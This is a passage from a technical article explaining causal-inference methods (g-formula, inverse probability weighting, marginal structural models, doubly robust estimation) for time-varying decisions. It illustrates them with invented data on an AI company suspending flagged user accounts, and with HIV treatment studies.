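The g-formula uses the flags that the strategy itself would produce, so it counts the escalations that cautious answers prevent. Stratified averaging uses the flags of all 20,000 accounts, as if cautious answers had no effect on escalation. The crude comparison uses only the flags of the accounts that received each combination, and reviewers chose those accounts largely because of their flags.

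Shinozaki and Suzuki's cohort has the same pattern. Standard adjustment treats 48% of people as having the intermediate factor, whatever their exposure. The g-formula instead uses 60% for people without the first exposure and 20% for people with it, and gives the true risks of 66% and 48% exactly.

The g-formula can use even the misleading regression coefficient from earlier. In the equation that fitted all eight rows, the coefficients were +2 points for cautious answers and +20 for the flag. Cautious answers also lower the flagged share by 20 percentage points, so with suspension held fixed, their total effect is 2 + (20 × −0.2) = −2 points, which is correct.

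### From two decisions to ninety days

With 90 daily steps, almost none of the possible histories of flags would appear in the records. Analysts therefore use models to fill the gaps and simulate a sample of histories instead of adding up all of them. This version is the parametric g-formula. In Lin and colleagues' software it works roughly as follows:

1. Arrange the records with one row per account per day, showing the warning signs, the safeguards and whether serious harm followed by the next day.
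2. Fit a model that predicts each warning sign from the earlier signs and safeguards.
3. Fit a model that predicts the next day's harm from the whole history so far.
4. Draw at least 10,000 starting points from the real accounts. For each one, simulate the signs day by day, apply the strategy's rule to them, and calculate the day's risk of harm.
5. Combine the daily risks into a 90-day risk for each simulated account, and average over all of them.
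6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other strategy, and subtract.

Suppose the strategy is to pause an account for 24 hours after each flag. The model gives one simulated account a 5% chance of a flag on day 1, and a random draw produces none. On day 2 the draw produces a flag, so the program pauses the account, whatever reviewers did in similar real cases. When the pause ends, the model may give the account only a 3% chance of another flag, if that was the usual rate after real pauses. The simulation therefore includes the feedback from each safeguard to later signs.

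Analysts usually calculate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They sample accounts with replacement, so some accounts appear more than once and others not at all, and then repeat the whole procedure on that sample, including the model fitting. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the 95% confidence interval. If one person can hold several accounts, analysts should sample people instead of accounts.

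If the 20,000 invented accounts were a random sample, the interval for the 6-point reduction would run from about 3.9 to 8.1 points. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the 1,200 flagged accounts with ordinary answers that reviewers left open, because the estimate uses them to represent all 6,000 such accounts, open or not. So even with a large data set, an estimate can depend heavily on a small group of accounts that reviewers treated unusually.

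The analyst must also decide how to handle events that make the harm impossible. If Y is violence against others, a user who dies by suicide can no longer commit it. Lin and colleagues offer two options. The analyst can simulate such deaths as part of each history, in which case a safeguard that prevents suicides could slightly increase the number of people able to attack someone. Or the analyst can treat the deaths as lost observations and estimate the risk of violence if nobody died first. The first option is easier to interpret, especially if the analyst reports suicides alongside violence.

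### Checking against the natural course

To check their models, analysts also simulate the natural course, in which safeguards follow the same pattern as in the records, and compare the simulated flags, suspensions and harms with the real ones. Models that can't reproduce the records are a poor guide to what would have happened under a different strategy. Lin and colleagues' software makes the comparison for harm automatically. If some accounts disappeared from the records partway through, a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the models are wrong, because the observed risk in the comparison isn't adjusted for which accounts disappeared.

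A model can pass the check and still give the wrong effect. Suppose an analyst of the invented data leaves cautious answers out of the model for flags, so that every simulated account has a 50% chance of a flag. The model then predicts too few flags for accounts with ordinary answers and too many for accounts with cautious ones. These errors cancel in the total, so the simulated natural course has flags on half of the accounts, suspensions on half and harm in 21%, exactly as in the records. But the estimated effect of both safeguards is −2 points instead of −6, the same error as in the stratified comparison.

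Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem. The simulated risk is 20% with ordinary answers and 22% with cautious ones, while the recorded risks are 21.8% and 20.2%. An analyst should therefore compare the simulated natural course with the records within each safeguard group, as well as overall.

### The g-null paradox

Even with all three assumptions satisfied, standard models can be unable to represent a safeguard that does nothing. Suppose a company sets the caution of its answers at one of five levels, and caution makes flags rarer without changing anyone's risk of harm. The analyst fits two common models. In the model for harm, a flag adds 20 points of risk and caution adds a fixed amount per level. In the model for flags, the probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

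| Caution level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a flag | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Flags' contribution to average risk, in points | 17.6 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The contribution from flags falls by 3.0, 4.6, 4.6 and 3.0 points from one level to the next. To show no effect, the caution term in the model for harm would have to rise by exactly those amounts. But it rises by the same amount at every step, so any value the analyst estimates for it produces a false effect between at least two of the levels. More data narrow the interval around the false effect without removing it, so in a large enough study, a test of the hypothesis of no effect will almost certainly reject that hypothesis even though it is true.

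This is the g-null paradox, which Robins and Larry Wasserman illustrated with a similar example in 1997. In *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021) explain that the errors can cancel only if the treatment has two levels and one coefficient is an exact function of the others. A model with a separate value for every possible history would also avoid the problem, but while it is easy to fit to the eight rows of the invented data, it is impossible to fit over 90 days.

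The problem can also arise when only some of the safeguards have an effect. McGrath and colleagues give an example in which only the later treatment matters, and the same models can't represent the earlier treatment having no effect. A company could face this problem when it asks whether a new early step adds anything to a series that already works.

McGrath and colleagues tested how large the errors can be by simulating studies of 10,000 people in which the average outcome was 500 whatever treatment people received. They generated 250 data sets for each of six scenarios. In the scenario with the longest follow-up and a treatment that could take any dose, a simple model that summarised the history of warning signs by its average gave an apparent effect of 50 points, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value of zero. When the model included each of the last ten values separately,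 the average error fell to about 14 points, and 73% of the intervals contained zero. With a yes-or-no treatment, the same change reduced the average error from 21 points to 1, and 94% of the intervals contained zero.

Earlier simulations had found little or no harm from the paradox, though one of them used smaller samples. McGrath and colleagues conclude that analysts should avoid overly simple models. AI developers can follow this advice because their data sets are large enough to support detailed models, but large data sets also make it easier to mistake a small modelling error for a real effect.

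Researchers who model epidemics face the same difficulty, because governments tighten restrictions when infections rise, and restrictions affect later infections. In *Causal Inference for Epidemic Models*, Bong, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) criticise the common practice of adding a term for restrictions to an epidemic model, fitting it to data and interpreting the term as a causal effect. They attribute the error to what they call phantoms, which are unrecorded factors that influence the outcome but not the intervention. Air quality is one example, since it may affect deaths from COVID-19 but rarely changes how much people move. Intent is a phantom in the invented accounts.

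In one of Bong and colleagues' examples, two successive restrictions have no effect on later infections, but a phantom influences infections at both times. The estimated coefficients for the restrictions still converge to nonzero values as the data grow. Bong and colleagues say that the problem disappears if every equation in the model is linear, which is rare for epidemics. They also say that it seems to have gone unnoticed in epidemic modelling. They recommend modelling the potential outcomes directly and fitting that model with weights.

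### Iterated regression

The analyst can also calculate the g-formula without modeling the warning signs, by starting with the last decision and working backwards. For the strategy "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", the analyst first fits a model for harm and uses it to predict each account's risk if reviewers had followed the rule at the end of the week. Among accounts with cautious answers, the predicted risk is 14% for the 6,000 without a flag and 30% for the 4,000 with one. The analyst then averages these predictions over the 10,000 accounts and gets 20.4%, as before. The warning signs don't need a model because the real accounts already have the right mix of flags.

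With more time steps, the predictions from each regression become the outcome for the regression one step earlier. Each strategy needs its own sequence, so a 90-day study with daily steps would need about 90 regressions per strategy, however many warning signs the company records. Not needing more regressions for more signs is a large advantage when the signs include scores, message counts and reviewers' notes, each of which would otherwise need a realistic model.

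In the example with five levels of caution, iterated regression would avoid the contradiction because it doesn't assume a curve for the flags, though its regressions can still be wrong. It produces no simulated histories, so the analyst needs a separate calculation to learn how many accounts a strategy would suspend. McGrath and colleagues suggest using it alongside the simulation method, since the two depend on different modelling assumptions. If their estimates disagree, at least one set of models is wrong.

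### Neural networks in place of simple models

A neural network can learn from a complicated history without an analyst specifying which past values matter. In *Deep Learning Methods for the Noniterative Conditional Expectation G-Formula for Causal Inference*, Rein, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the models for signs and outcomes with networks designed for sequences. They tested the method by estimating how a class of drugs affected the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in simulated people with HIV, followed for up to 60 months. They took the true risks from simulations of a million people.

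The hardest setting, in which every value depended on the entire past, gave these average errors with 10,000 people:

| Error in percentage points | Natural course | Always treat | Never treat | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models | 7.4 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| More flexible models | 5.1 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Neural networks | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The networks estimated the risk under each strategy far better than the simple models did, but estimated the difference between the two risks only slightly better. The simple models made errors of similar size for both strategies, and these mostly cancelled in the difference. The simple models estimated the risk ratio slightly better than the networks. The more flexible models matched the natural course more closely than the simple ones but estimated the effect much worse, which is another reason not to choose a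 model only by how well it matches the natural course.

With only 1,000 people and simpler histories, the networks' error in the risk difference was 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the standard models. Rein and colleagues leave confidence intervals for future work, so a company could not yet tell from this method alone whether an estimated effect was larger than chance would produce. McGrath and colleagues are more sceptical of machine learning here. They cite simulations in which it did worse than standard models when used in a method of this kind, and say it works better in methods that model both the outcome and the treatment.

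### A comparison with a randomised trial

In a simulation, researchers know the true effect because they set it. Comparing observational estimates with a randomised trial is a harder test because it also covers the assumptions about real doctors and patients. Lodi, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Estimates in Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, made this comparison for early HIV treatment. They used START, a trial with 4,685 participants, and observational data from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, which combines cohorts of patients.

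The START trial enrolled people whose CD4 count was above 500. Half were assigned to start treatment immediately and half to wait until their count fell below 350 or they developed AIDS. The second plan is a dynamic strategy with a threshold, much like "suspend once the score rises above c". *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* reports that serious illness or death occurred in 42 people assigned to immediate treatment (1.8%) and 96 assigned to wait (4.1%), a hazard ratio of 0.43.

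About 30% of the people assigned to wait for antiretroviral therapy started it earlier than the plan allowed, which made them more like the group assigned to immediate treatment. *The per-protocol effect of immediate versus deferred antiretroviral therapy initiation* used the parametric g-formula to estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the assigned plan. The estimated five-year risk was 3.2% with immediate treatment and 7.0% with waiting, a difference of 3.8 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5). Comparing the groups as assigned gave a difference of 3.1 points.

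Researchers should therefore compare an observational study of people who actually followed each plan with the 3.8. If that study also found 3.8, a reader who knew only the 3.1 might conclude that observational studies exaggerate. To avoid such mismatches, Lodi and colleagues propose three steps, which they illustrate with the two HIV studies. Researchers first align the protocols, including who is eligible, which strategies they compare, what counts as an outcome and when follow-up starts and ends. They then align the statistical analysis. Finally, they test how much any remaining differences between the studies could matter. A gap that remains after all three steps is better evidence of confounding than a gap between two published figures.

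The systematic review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* found that observational studies designed to imitate a trial agreed with randomised trials in 79% of cases by one measure and 69% by another. The first measure usually counts two estimates as agreeing if chance could explain the difference, so an imprecise study easily meets it. The second usually requires the observational estimate to lie within the trial's confidence interval.

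The review also cites a less encouraging analysis of observational studies that used routine health records and were published before trials on the same questions. In 16 comparisons, these studies tended to overstate the mortality benefit, with an average ratio of 1.31 between the two kinds of estimate (95% interval 1.03 to 1.65). An AI developer's situation is closer to that of these studies, because the developer would have routine records and usually no trial result to aim for.

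## How do weighting and marginal structural models reach the same estimate?

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same estimate of harm as the g-formula, but it models what reviewers do rather than what users do. The analyst takes the accounts that received the safeguards being studied and weights each one by the inverse of its probability of receiving them, given its history. If reviewers suspended an account but left most similar accounts open, the suspended account gets a large weight because it also has to represent the others. The method needs the same three assumptions as the g-formula.

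### Weighting the invented accounts

Of the 20,000 invented accounts, 4,400 received both safeguards, and 1,200 of these had no flag. An unflagged account had a 50% chance of cautious answers and then a 20% chance of suspension. The probability of receiving both was therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which gives a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The other 3,200 accounts had a flag, which made suspension four times as likely, so their weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. Together the 4,400 accounts stand for

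(1,200 × 10) + (3,200 × 2.5) = 20,000 accounts

(120 × 10) + (960 × 2.5) = 3,600 harms

The risk is 3,600 out of 20,000, or 18%, as with the g-formula. Here is the same calculation for all eight groups:

| Cautious answers | Flag | Suspended | Accounts | Weight | Weighted accounts | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3,200 | 2.5 | 8,000 | 960 |
| no | no | yes | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 640 |
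| no | yes | no | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 3,840 |
| no | yes | yes | 4,800 | 2.5 | 12,000 | 3,360 |
| yes | no | no | 4,800 | 2.5 | 12,000 | 1,680 |
| yes | no | yes | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| yes | yes | no | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 2,720 |
| yes | yes | yes | 3,200 | 2.5 | 8,000 | 2,400 |

Each combination of safeguards now has 20,000 weighted accounts. The risk is 24% with neither safeguard, 22% with cautious answers only, 20% with suspension only and 18% with both.

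In the weighted population, half of the flagged accounts and half of the unflagged ones are suspended. The flag no longer predicts suspension, so it can't confound the comparison. But flags are still rarer after cautious answers (40% versus 60%), so the estimate includes the benefit of cautious answers preventing escalations. The weights also balance harmful intent, which nobody recorded, so that exactly half of the weighted accounts in each of the four combinations of answer and suspension belong to people with that intent.

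Weighting and the g-formula agree because the probabilities cancel. The share of all accounts with answers a0, flag status l and decision a1 is

P(a0) × P(l | a0) × P(a1 | a0, l)

The share of accounts that follow the strategy and have flag status l is P(a0) P(l | a0) P(a1 | a0, l). Weighting divides this by P(a0) and P(a1 | a0, l), which leaves P(l | a0), the share of accounts that would have flag status l under the strategy. The g-formula averages the risks using these same shares.

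For the dynamic strategy "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", the analyst keeps the 4,800 unflagged accounts that stayed open and the 3,200 flagged accounts that reviewers suspended. Each of these 8,000 accounts had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of receiving what the strategy prescribes, so each gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. After weighting, they represent 20,000 accounts with 4,080 harms, or 20.4%, which again matches the g-formula.

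### The model and the method of fitting it

One equation summarises the four weighted risks, in percentage points:

average risk under (a0, a1) = 24 − 2·a0 − 4·a1

This is a marginal structural model. It is marginal because it describes averages over all accounts, flagged or not, and structural because it describes potential outcomes instead of recorded ones. The model is an assumption about how average risk depends on the strategy, and weighting is one way to estimate the numbers in it, so Shinozaki and Suzuki warn against equating the two. An analyst could also report the four weighted risks from the invented data without any model.

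The analyst fits the model with an ordinary regression of harm on the two safeguards, weighting each account. The flag affects the result only through these weights. The weighted regression gives the correct effects of −4 points for suspension and −2 for cautious answers, whereas the unweighted regression made suspension appear to raise the risk by 7.7 points.

A model with an intercept and one coefficient per decision uses three numbers to describe the four risks from two decisions, but only seven to describe the 64 static strategies from six decisions. Using fewer numbers makes the estimates more precise, but the model may be wrong. If the analyst assumes that every safeguard has the same effect, the weighted fit is a risk of 24% minus 3 percentage points per safeguard. This is correct for both safeguards together (18%) but gives 21% for either one alone, when the true risks are 22% with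 cautious answers and 20% with suspension. A company relying on this model would not know that suspension reduces the risk by twice as much as cautious answers do. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's invented cohort, the same simplification gives a risk of 57% for either exposure alone, when the true risks are 52% and 62%.

*Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments* (Martin, Santacatterina and Díaz, 2024) assumes the model will usually be wrong and treats it as the best simple approximation to the true risks. The analyst then has to state how much each strategy counts in the fit, because this changes what is being estimated. If "cautious answers only" counted more than the other strategies in the example, the fitted line would move closer to that strategy's 22%.

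If the model for the weights is wrong, marginal structural models that would otherwise agree can give different estimates. Shinozaki and Suzuki fitted two marginal structural models, both of which could describe the true risks exactly. With correct weights, both estimated the risk without any exposure at its true value of 66%. When the weights came from a model for the second exposure that was too simple, one estimated 65.5% and the other 62.5%.

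The model for the weights has to include every warning sign that influenced reviewers and predicts harm, but the marginal structural model doesn't need any of them. It can include characteristics fixed at the start, such as the user's age, to show whether the effect differs between groups.

### Weights over many days

With daily decisions, an account's weight is a product over all the days so far:

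W = product over t of 1 / P(Aₜ | earlier safeguards, warning signs up to day t)

Here Aₜ is the decision reviewers made on day t. Analysts usually estimate its probability with a logistic regression of each day's decision on the account's history.

These products can become very large. Suppose an account's flags give it a 5% chance of suspension every day, and it stays open for 90 days. The probability of this is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, so the account counts as 101. Stabilised weights reduce the problem by putting a second probability on top:

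SW = product over t of P(Aₜ | earlier safeguards) / P(Aₜ | earlier safeguards, warning signs up to day t)

If accounts still open have on average a 3% chance of suspension each day, the numerator is 0.97⁹⁰, or 6.4%, and the weight falls from 101 to 6.5. The numerator may also include characteristics fixed at the start, but Shinozaki and Suzuki note that the marginal structural model must then include them too.

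In the invented data, stabilising the weights changes their range from 2.5–10 to 0.55–2.8. Among accounts with both safeguards, an unflagged account still counts four times as much as a flagged one, so the estimate for that combination stays at 18%. Stabilising improves precision only when a simplified model combines information from several strategies.

Some people drop out of the data before day 90, for example because they move to a country whose records the company can't search. The analyst can estimate each person's probability of remaining under observation, given their history, and multiply the safeguard weight by a similar ratio for this probability. People who remain then also represent similar people who dropped out. (This doesn't help if the company loses track of every suspended user.)

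Multiplying the treatment weights by the weights for missing data makes the combined weights more variable. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* (Segura‐Buisan, Leyrat and Gomes, 2023) compared this approach with keeping the treatment weights but handling missing data by multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. In their simulations, imputation consistently had low bias and gave more precise estimates than weighting for the missing data. A company with patchy records could therefore use weights for the safeguards and imputation for the gaps.

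To study the time until harm, analysts can arrange the data with one row per account per day and fit a weighted logistic regression:

logit P(harm on day t | no harm before) = b₀(t) + b₁·A(t−1) + b₂·V

V stands for characteristics fixed at the start, and b₀(t) lets the underlying risk change over time. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. When harm on any single day is rare, e to the power b₁ is close to the hazard ratio. Keogh and colleagues explain how to convert such a model into a difference in risk. The analyst uses the model to predict each day's risk under both strategies, then calculates each strategy's 90-day risk as 1 minus the product of its daily chances of avoiding harm.

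### Zidovudine

*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) applied this method to 2,178 men with HIV from four American metropolitan areas. The men had visits every six months, and half were followed for at least 69 months. During the study, 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died. A low CD4 count made death more likely and also led men to start the drug, and the drug then affected later CD4 counts. Escalation plays the same two roles in the invented data.

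The researchers divided the follow-up into 143,194 person-months. They estimated each man's probability of starting zidovudine in a given month from his latest blood counts, his symptoms and any AIDS-defining illness, and assumed that men who started the drug stayed on it. They also weighted for dropout. The death rate with zidovudine, divided by the rate without it, was:

| Analysis | Ratio of death rates | 95% interval |
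|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.55 | 2.95 to 4.27 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.32 | 1.92 to 2.81 |
| Stabilised weights | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
| Unstabilised weights | 0.76 | 0.54 to 1.05 |

In the zidovudine example mentioned earlier, the drug still appeared to increase the death rate after adjusting for health at the start, because men whose health worsened later were more likely to start it. After weighting, zidovudine appeared to lower the death rate by about a quarter. This result depends on the recorded measurements capturing everything that influenced both the decision to start zidovudine and survival.

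Ordinary regression software miscalculates the uncertainty for weighted data because it ignores that many rows belong to the same person. With unstabilised weights, it gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.80, far narrower than the valid 0.54 to 1.05. An analyst who trusted the software would have been nearly certain of a benefit when the data were also compatible with no effect. Hernán and colleagues used robust standard errors, which allow for the repeated rows and tend to make the interval slightly too wide.

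### The price of large weights

The 4,400 invented accounts with both safeguards stand for 20,000, but they contain less information than 4,400 equally weighted accounts. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 20,000² / (1,200 × 10² + 3,200 × 2.5²) ≈ 2,857

The estimate loses more than a third of the information because it depends so heavily on 1,200 accounts. For "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", all 8,000 accounts have the same weight, so the effective sample size is also 8,000. Reviewers mostly suspended flagged accounts and left others open, so their records contain plenty of evidence about that strategy. Strategies that differ more from what reviewers usually do are harder to evaluate.

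The formula is a rule of thumb that ignores differences in how much outcomes vary. With both safeguards, the heavily weighted accounts have a risk of only 10%, so their outcomes vary little and the real figure is closer to 3,700. With neither safeguard, the heavily weighted accounts have a risk of 32%, and the real figure is about 2,500.

Analysts check the distribution of the weights before trusting an estimate. Stabilised weights should average about 1, as they do in the invented data, because they only shift influence from some accounts to others. An average far from 1 suggests that the model for the weights is wrong or that some histories have almost no comparable accounts. But an average of 1 doesn't show that the model is right. If the analyst left the flag out of the model, every stabilised weight would be exactly 1, and the estimate would be the same as the crude comparison, in which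 the safeguards appear to raise the risk by 7.1 points. Analysts should therefore also check whether the flag still predicts suspension after weighting.

A few extreme weights can dominate the result, so analysts often truncate them, which means lowering every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. In the invented data this has a large effect:

| Largest weight allowed | Risk with both | Risk with neither | Difference | Effective sample size for each |
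|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.0% | 24.0% | −6.0 points | 2,857 |
| 8 | 19.1% | 22.9% | −3.8 points | 3,200 |
| 5 | 21.4% | 20.6% | +0.9 points | 3,920 |
| 2.5 | 24.5% | 17.5% | +7.1 points | 4,400 |

Lowering the limit increases the effective sample size but brings back some of the confounding. With a limit of 2.5, all the weights are equal and the result is the crude comparison. Analysts usually truncate only the most extreme few per cent of weights, whereas the limit here affects 27% of the accounts in each group, but the direction of the trade-off is the same.

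In simulations from *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, truncating weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, or the 5th and 95th, made estimated survival curves less variable but biased them. The people with the largest weights had rare combinations of history and treatment, so truncation reduced the influence of some of the most informative cases. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* describes limiting the estimated probabilities instead of the weights. With a limit of 0.05, for example, any probability below 5% becomes 5% and any above 95% becomes 95%.

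No rule determines the best limit. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* calls its choice of the 95th percentile "somewhat arbitrary" and suggests truncating progressively to see how the results change. In the invented data, this would show that the sign of the estimated effect depends on the limit. Truncation is also less worthwhile in large data sets, where estimates are already fairly precise and the added bias can outweigh the gain in precision, so companies with millions of accounts should be wary of it.

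Starting a new imitation trial at each visit can also reduce extreme weights. Keogh and colleagues compared this design with weighting whole treatment histories from a single starting point. The repeated trials tended to have less extreme weights and gave more precise risk differences at most follow-up times, though in some scenarios this reversed late in the study.

### Copying accounts for dynamic strategies

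Among the 10,000 invented accounts with cautious answers, the 3,200 that reviewers suspended after a flag followed both "suspend everyone" and "suspend if flagged". To count them under both strategies, the analyst makes one copy of each of the 10,000 accounts per strategy. When an account departs from a strategy, the analyst censors its copy for that strategy. The remaining copies receive extra weight to represent similar censored copies.

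For "suspend everyone", 4,400 copies remain. Unflagged accounts had a 20% chance of suspension, so each remaining unflagged copy counts as 5, and each flagged copy counts as 1.25. The weighted copies represent 10,000 accounts with 1,800 harms, or 18%. For "suspend if flagged", 8,000 copies remain. Each counts as 1.25, so they represent 10,000 accounts, with 2,040 harms, or 20.4%. The analyst has to calculate uncertainty by account, not by copy, because the same 960 harms among flagged, suspended accounts appear in both estimates.

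*Marginal Structural Models to Assess Delays in Second-Line HIV Treatment Initiation* used this method to study patients in South Africa whose first HIV treatment had failed. The researchers made six copies of each patient's records, one for each strategy: switch to the second treatment within 1.5 months, after 1.5 to 3 months, after 3 to 6, after 6 to 12, after more than 12, or never. They divided the records into half-month steps and censored each copy when the patient departed from its strategy. If a patient died in the first month without switching, the death counted under all six strategies because the patient had not yet departed from any of them. The weights accounted for how a patient's condition influenced when they switched.

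Copying also removes the immortal time bias that made a useless ban appear to lower the 30-day risk from 30% to 22% in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts. If the analyst copies every account, the 49 harms that came before the bans count under both "ban at the end of day 5" and "never ban". That leaves 951 accounts that had not yet caused harm, of which 475 were banned and 476 were not, and each group represents all 951 under its own strategy. The estimated 30-day risk is 26% under both strategies, which correctly shows that the ban has no effect.

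If a safeguard rule has a grace period, such as "suspend within seven days", the accounts that reviewers suspend on day 7 have to represent all those still open then. If 100 similar accounts are still open that day and reviewers suspend 20 of them, each of the 20 counts as five accounts.

Analysts can also make a copy for every threshold from, say, 0.5 to 0.9 and fit a marginal structural model in which harm changes smoothly with the threshold. Shinozaki and Suzuki caution that models for dynamic strategies can require strong assumptions and that the usual stabilised weights are not always valid for them. In the invented data, for example, the usual stabilised weights for "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged" are 0.7 for unflagged accounts and 0.55 for flagged ones. These weights lower the flagged share from 40% to 34% and the estimated risk from 20.4% to 19.5%. They distort the mix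 of flags because their numerator depends on whether reviewers suspended the account, which under this strategy depends on the flag.

Some strategies also specify how often to check for warning signs. Neugebauer and colleagues treat each decision to measure a patient's A1c as a second treatment, so the weights also include the probability of that decision. Few patients follow a rigid schedule, such as a test exactly every three months, so there is little data on such schedules. Neugebauer and colleagues show that a weaker positivity requirement is enough if testing affects health only through the treatment that follows. For accounts, the equivalent assumption is plausible when a classifier scores messages without the user noticing, but less so when a reviewer's questions alert the user.

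### Which models have to be right

In the invented data, weighting and the g-formula agree exactly because neither needs a model. Over 90 days both need models, so their estimates can differ. The simulation version of the g-formula needs correct models for the warning signs and for harm. Weighting needs correct models for the safeguard decisions and for dropout, as well as a suitable marginal structural model if the analyst uses one.

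A company probably understands how its reviewers make decisions better than why people become violent, because it wrote the policy and its logs contain much of what reviewers saw. This favours weighting, unless reviewers apply the policy so strictly that some flagged accounts have no comparison group.

Weighting also avoids the g-null paradox. If five levels of caution have no effect on harm, a marginal structural model with a coefficient of zero describes this exactly, whatever the shape of the relationship between caution and flags. But when all the models are correct, the g-formula usually gives more precise estimates because it doesn't rely on a few heavily weighted accounts.

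### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a model for harm with a model for the safeguard decisions, and with enough data it gives the correct answer if either one is right. In a simple version, the analyst predicts harm under the strategy and then adds a correction:

estimate = average predicted risk + weighted average of (actual harm − predicted risk)

Suppose the analyst wants the risk with both safeguards but leaves the flag out of the harm model, which then predicts 24.5% for everyone. With correct weights, the actual harm averages 18%, so the correction is −6.5 points and the estimate is 18%. If instead the harm model is right and the weights omit the flag, the predictions are 10% for unflagged accounts and 30% for flagged ones, which average 18% over the accounts with cautious answers. These predictions match the actual harm in both groups, so the correction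 is zero whatever the weights are. If both the harm model and the weights omit the flag, the estimate is 24.5%, as in the crude comparison. Full versions of the method include a correction at each decision.

Neugebauer and colleagues name two common versions, augmented inverse probability weighting and targeted minimum loss-based estimation. Sofrygin and colleagues used the second to compare A1c thresholds.

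Martin and colleagues developed an estimator with stronger protection, called sequential double robustness. At each time point, either of the two models may be wrong, but not both. For example, the analyst's model for cautious answers could be right and the model for suspension wrong, as long as the model for what follows suspension is right.

Doubly robust estimators also address a problem with machine learning. A flexible algorithm may predict reviewers' decisions better than logistic regression, but no general theory guarantees correct confidence intervals when the analyst puts its predictions directly into the weights. In a suitable doubly robust estimator, the error depends roughly on the product of the errors in the treatment and outcome models. If both errors shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, then with 10,000 accounts each is on the order of 1/10 and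 their product 1/100, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error.

*Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2025) combines several machine-learning algorithms for each of the two models, to make the result depend less on any one algorithm. Applied to a study of 11,868 adolescents with hundreds of possible confounders, the method estimated that insufficient sleep had a cumulative negative effect on cognitive performance. In the paper's simulations, it was less biased than ordinary weighting, the g-formula or targeted minimum loss-based estimation. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, since researchers usually test a new method in settings that suit it.

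*Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that fits an AI company's situation more closely. The estimator compares treatments that last for a limited period, after which care continues as usual, and shows how the effect on survival depends on a patient's history. A company could use it to estimate how a 24-hour pause changes the 90-day risk for accounts with a particular pattern of flags, with reviewers carrying on as normal afterwards. The estimator is correct if either the survival models are right or the treatment and dropout models are both right. A company with a good model of its reviewers but a poor model of which users it loses track of would therefore still depend on its model for harm.

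Shinozaki and Suzuki point out that double robustness does not correct a wrong marginal structural model. If the analyst assumes that both safeguards have the same effect, a doubly robust estimator still gives 21% for either one alone. It also can't adjust for anything missing from the records.

### Structural nested models

Robins also developed structural nested models, which describe the effect of each safeguard given the history up to that point. They can show whether suspension works better after a flag than without one, which marginal structural models generally can't do because they average over later warning signs.

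To fit such a model, the analyst starts with the last decision and finds the effect that must be removed for suspended and open accounts with the same history to have equal risk. In the invented data, adding 4 percentage points back to suspended accounts' risk does this for every history, so the effect of suspension is −4 points. After this adjustment, the average risk is 22% for accounts with cautious answers and 24% for those with ordinary ones, so the effect of cautious answers is −2 points. Shinozaki and Suzuki describe the method as theoretically superior but rarely used in epidemiology, probably because its theory is complex and its results are harder to interpret.

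## What if reviewers know more than the records show, or every flagged user is restricted?

The g-formula and weighting recovered the true effects in the invented data because the reviewers knew only whether an account was flagged. Real reviewers also read the surrounding conversation, and OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the log omits what they notice, accounts with the same recorded history may not be comparable.

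### A trait that only the reviewers saw

Reviewers suspended 4,800 of the 6,000 invented accounts with ordinary answers and a flag. Suppose that some of these accounts' conversations mention a date for an attack, and that the log has no field for this. Accounts that mention a date have a risk of harm 10 percentage points higher, and suspension still lowers the risk by 4 points. Because reviewers notice the dates, half of the suspended accounts mention one, compared with 10% of the open accounts.

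| | Suspended | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Accounts with the trait | 2,400 (50%) | 120 (10%) |
| Risk without the trait | 23% | 27% |
| Risk with the trait | 33% | 37% |
| Risk in the records | 28% | 28% |

Suspension appears to have no effect because the bias cancels the true reduction of 4 points. The bias is the effect of the trait multiplied by the difference in how common it is between suspended and open accounts, 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +4 points. A rarer, more serious trait that added 50 points could produce the same bias if it were present in only 10% of suspended accounts and 2% of open ones.

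The g-formula, weighting and doubly robust estimators would all give this wrong answer, because they compare accounts with the same recorded history. Agreement between them is not evidence against hidden confounding. Adding more accounts would only narrow the interval around zero.

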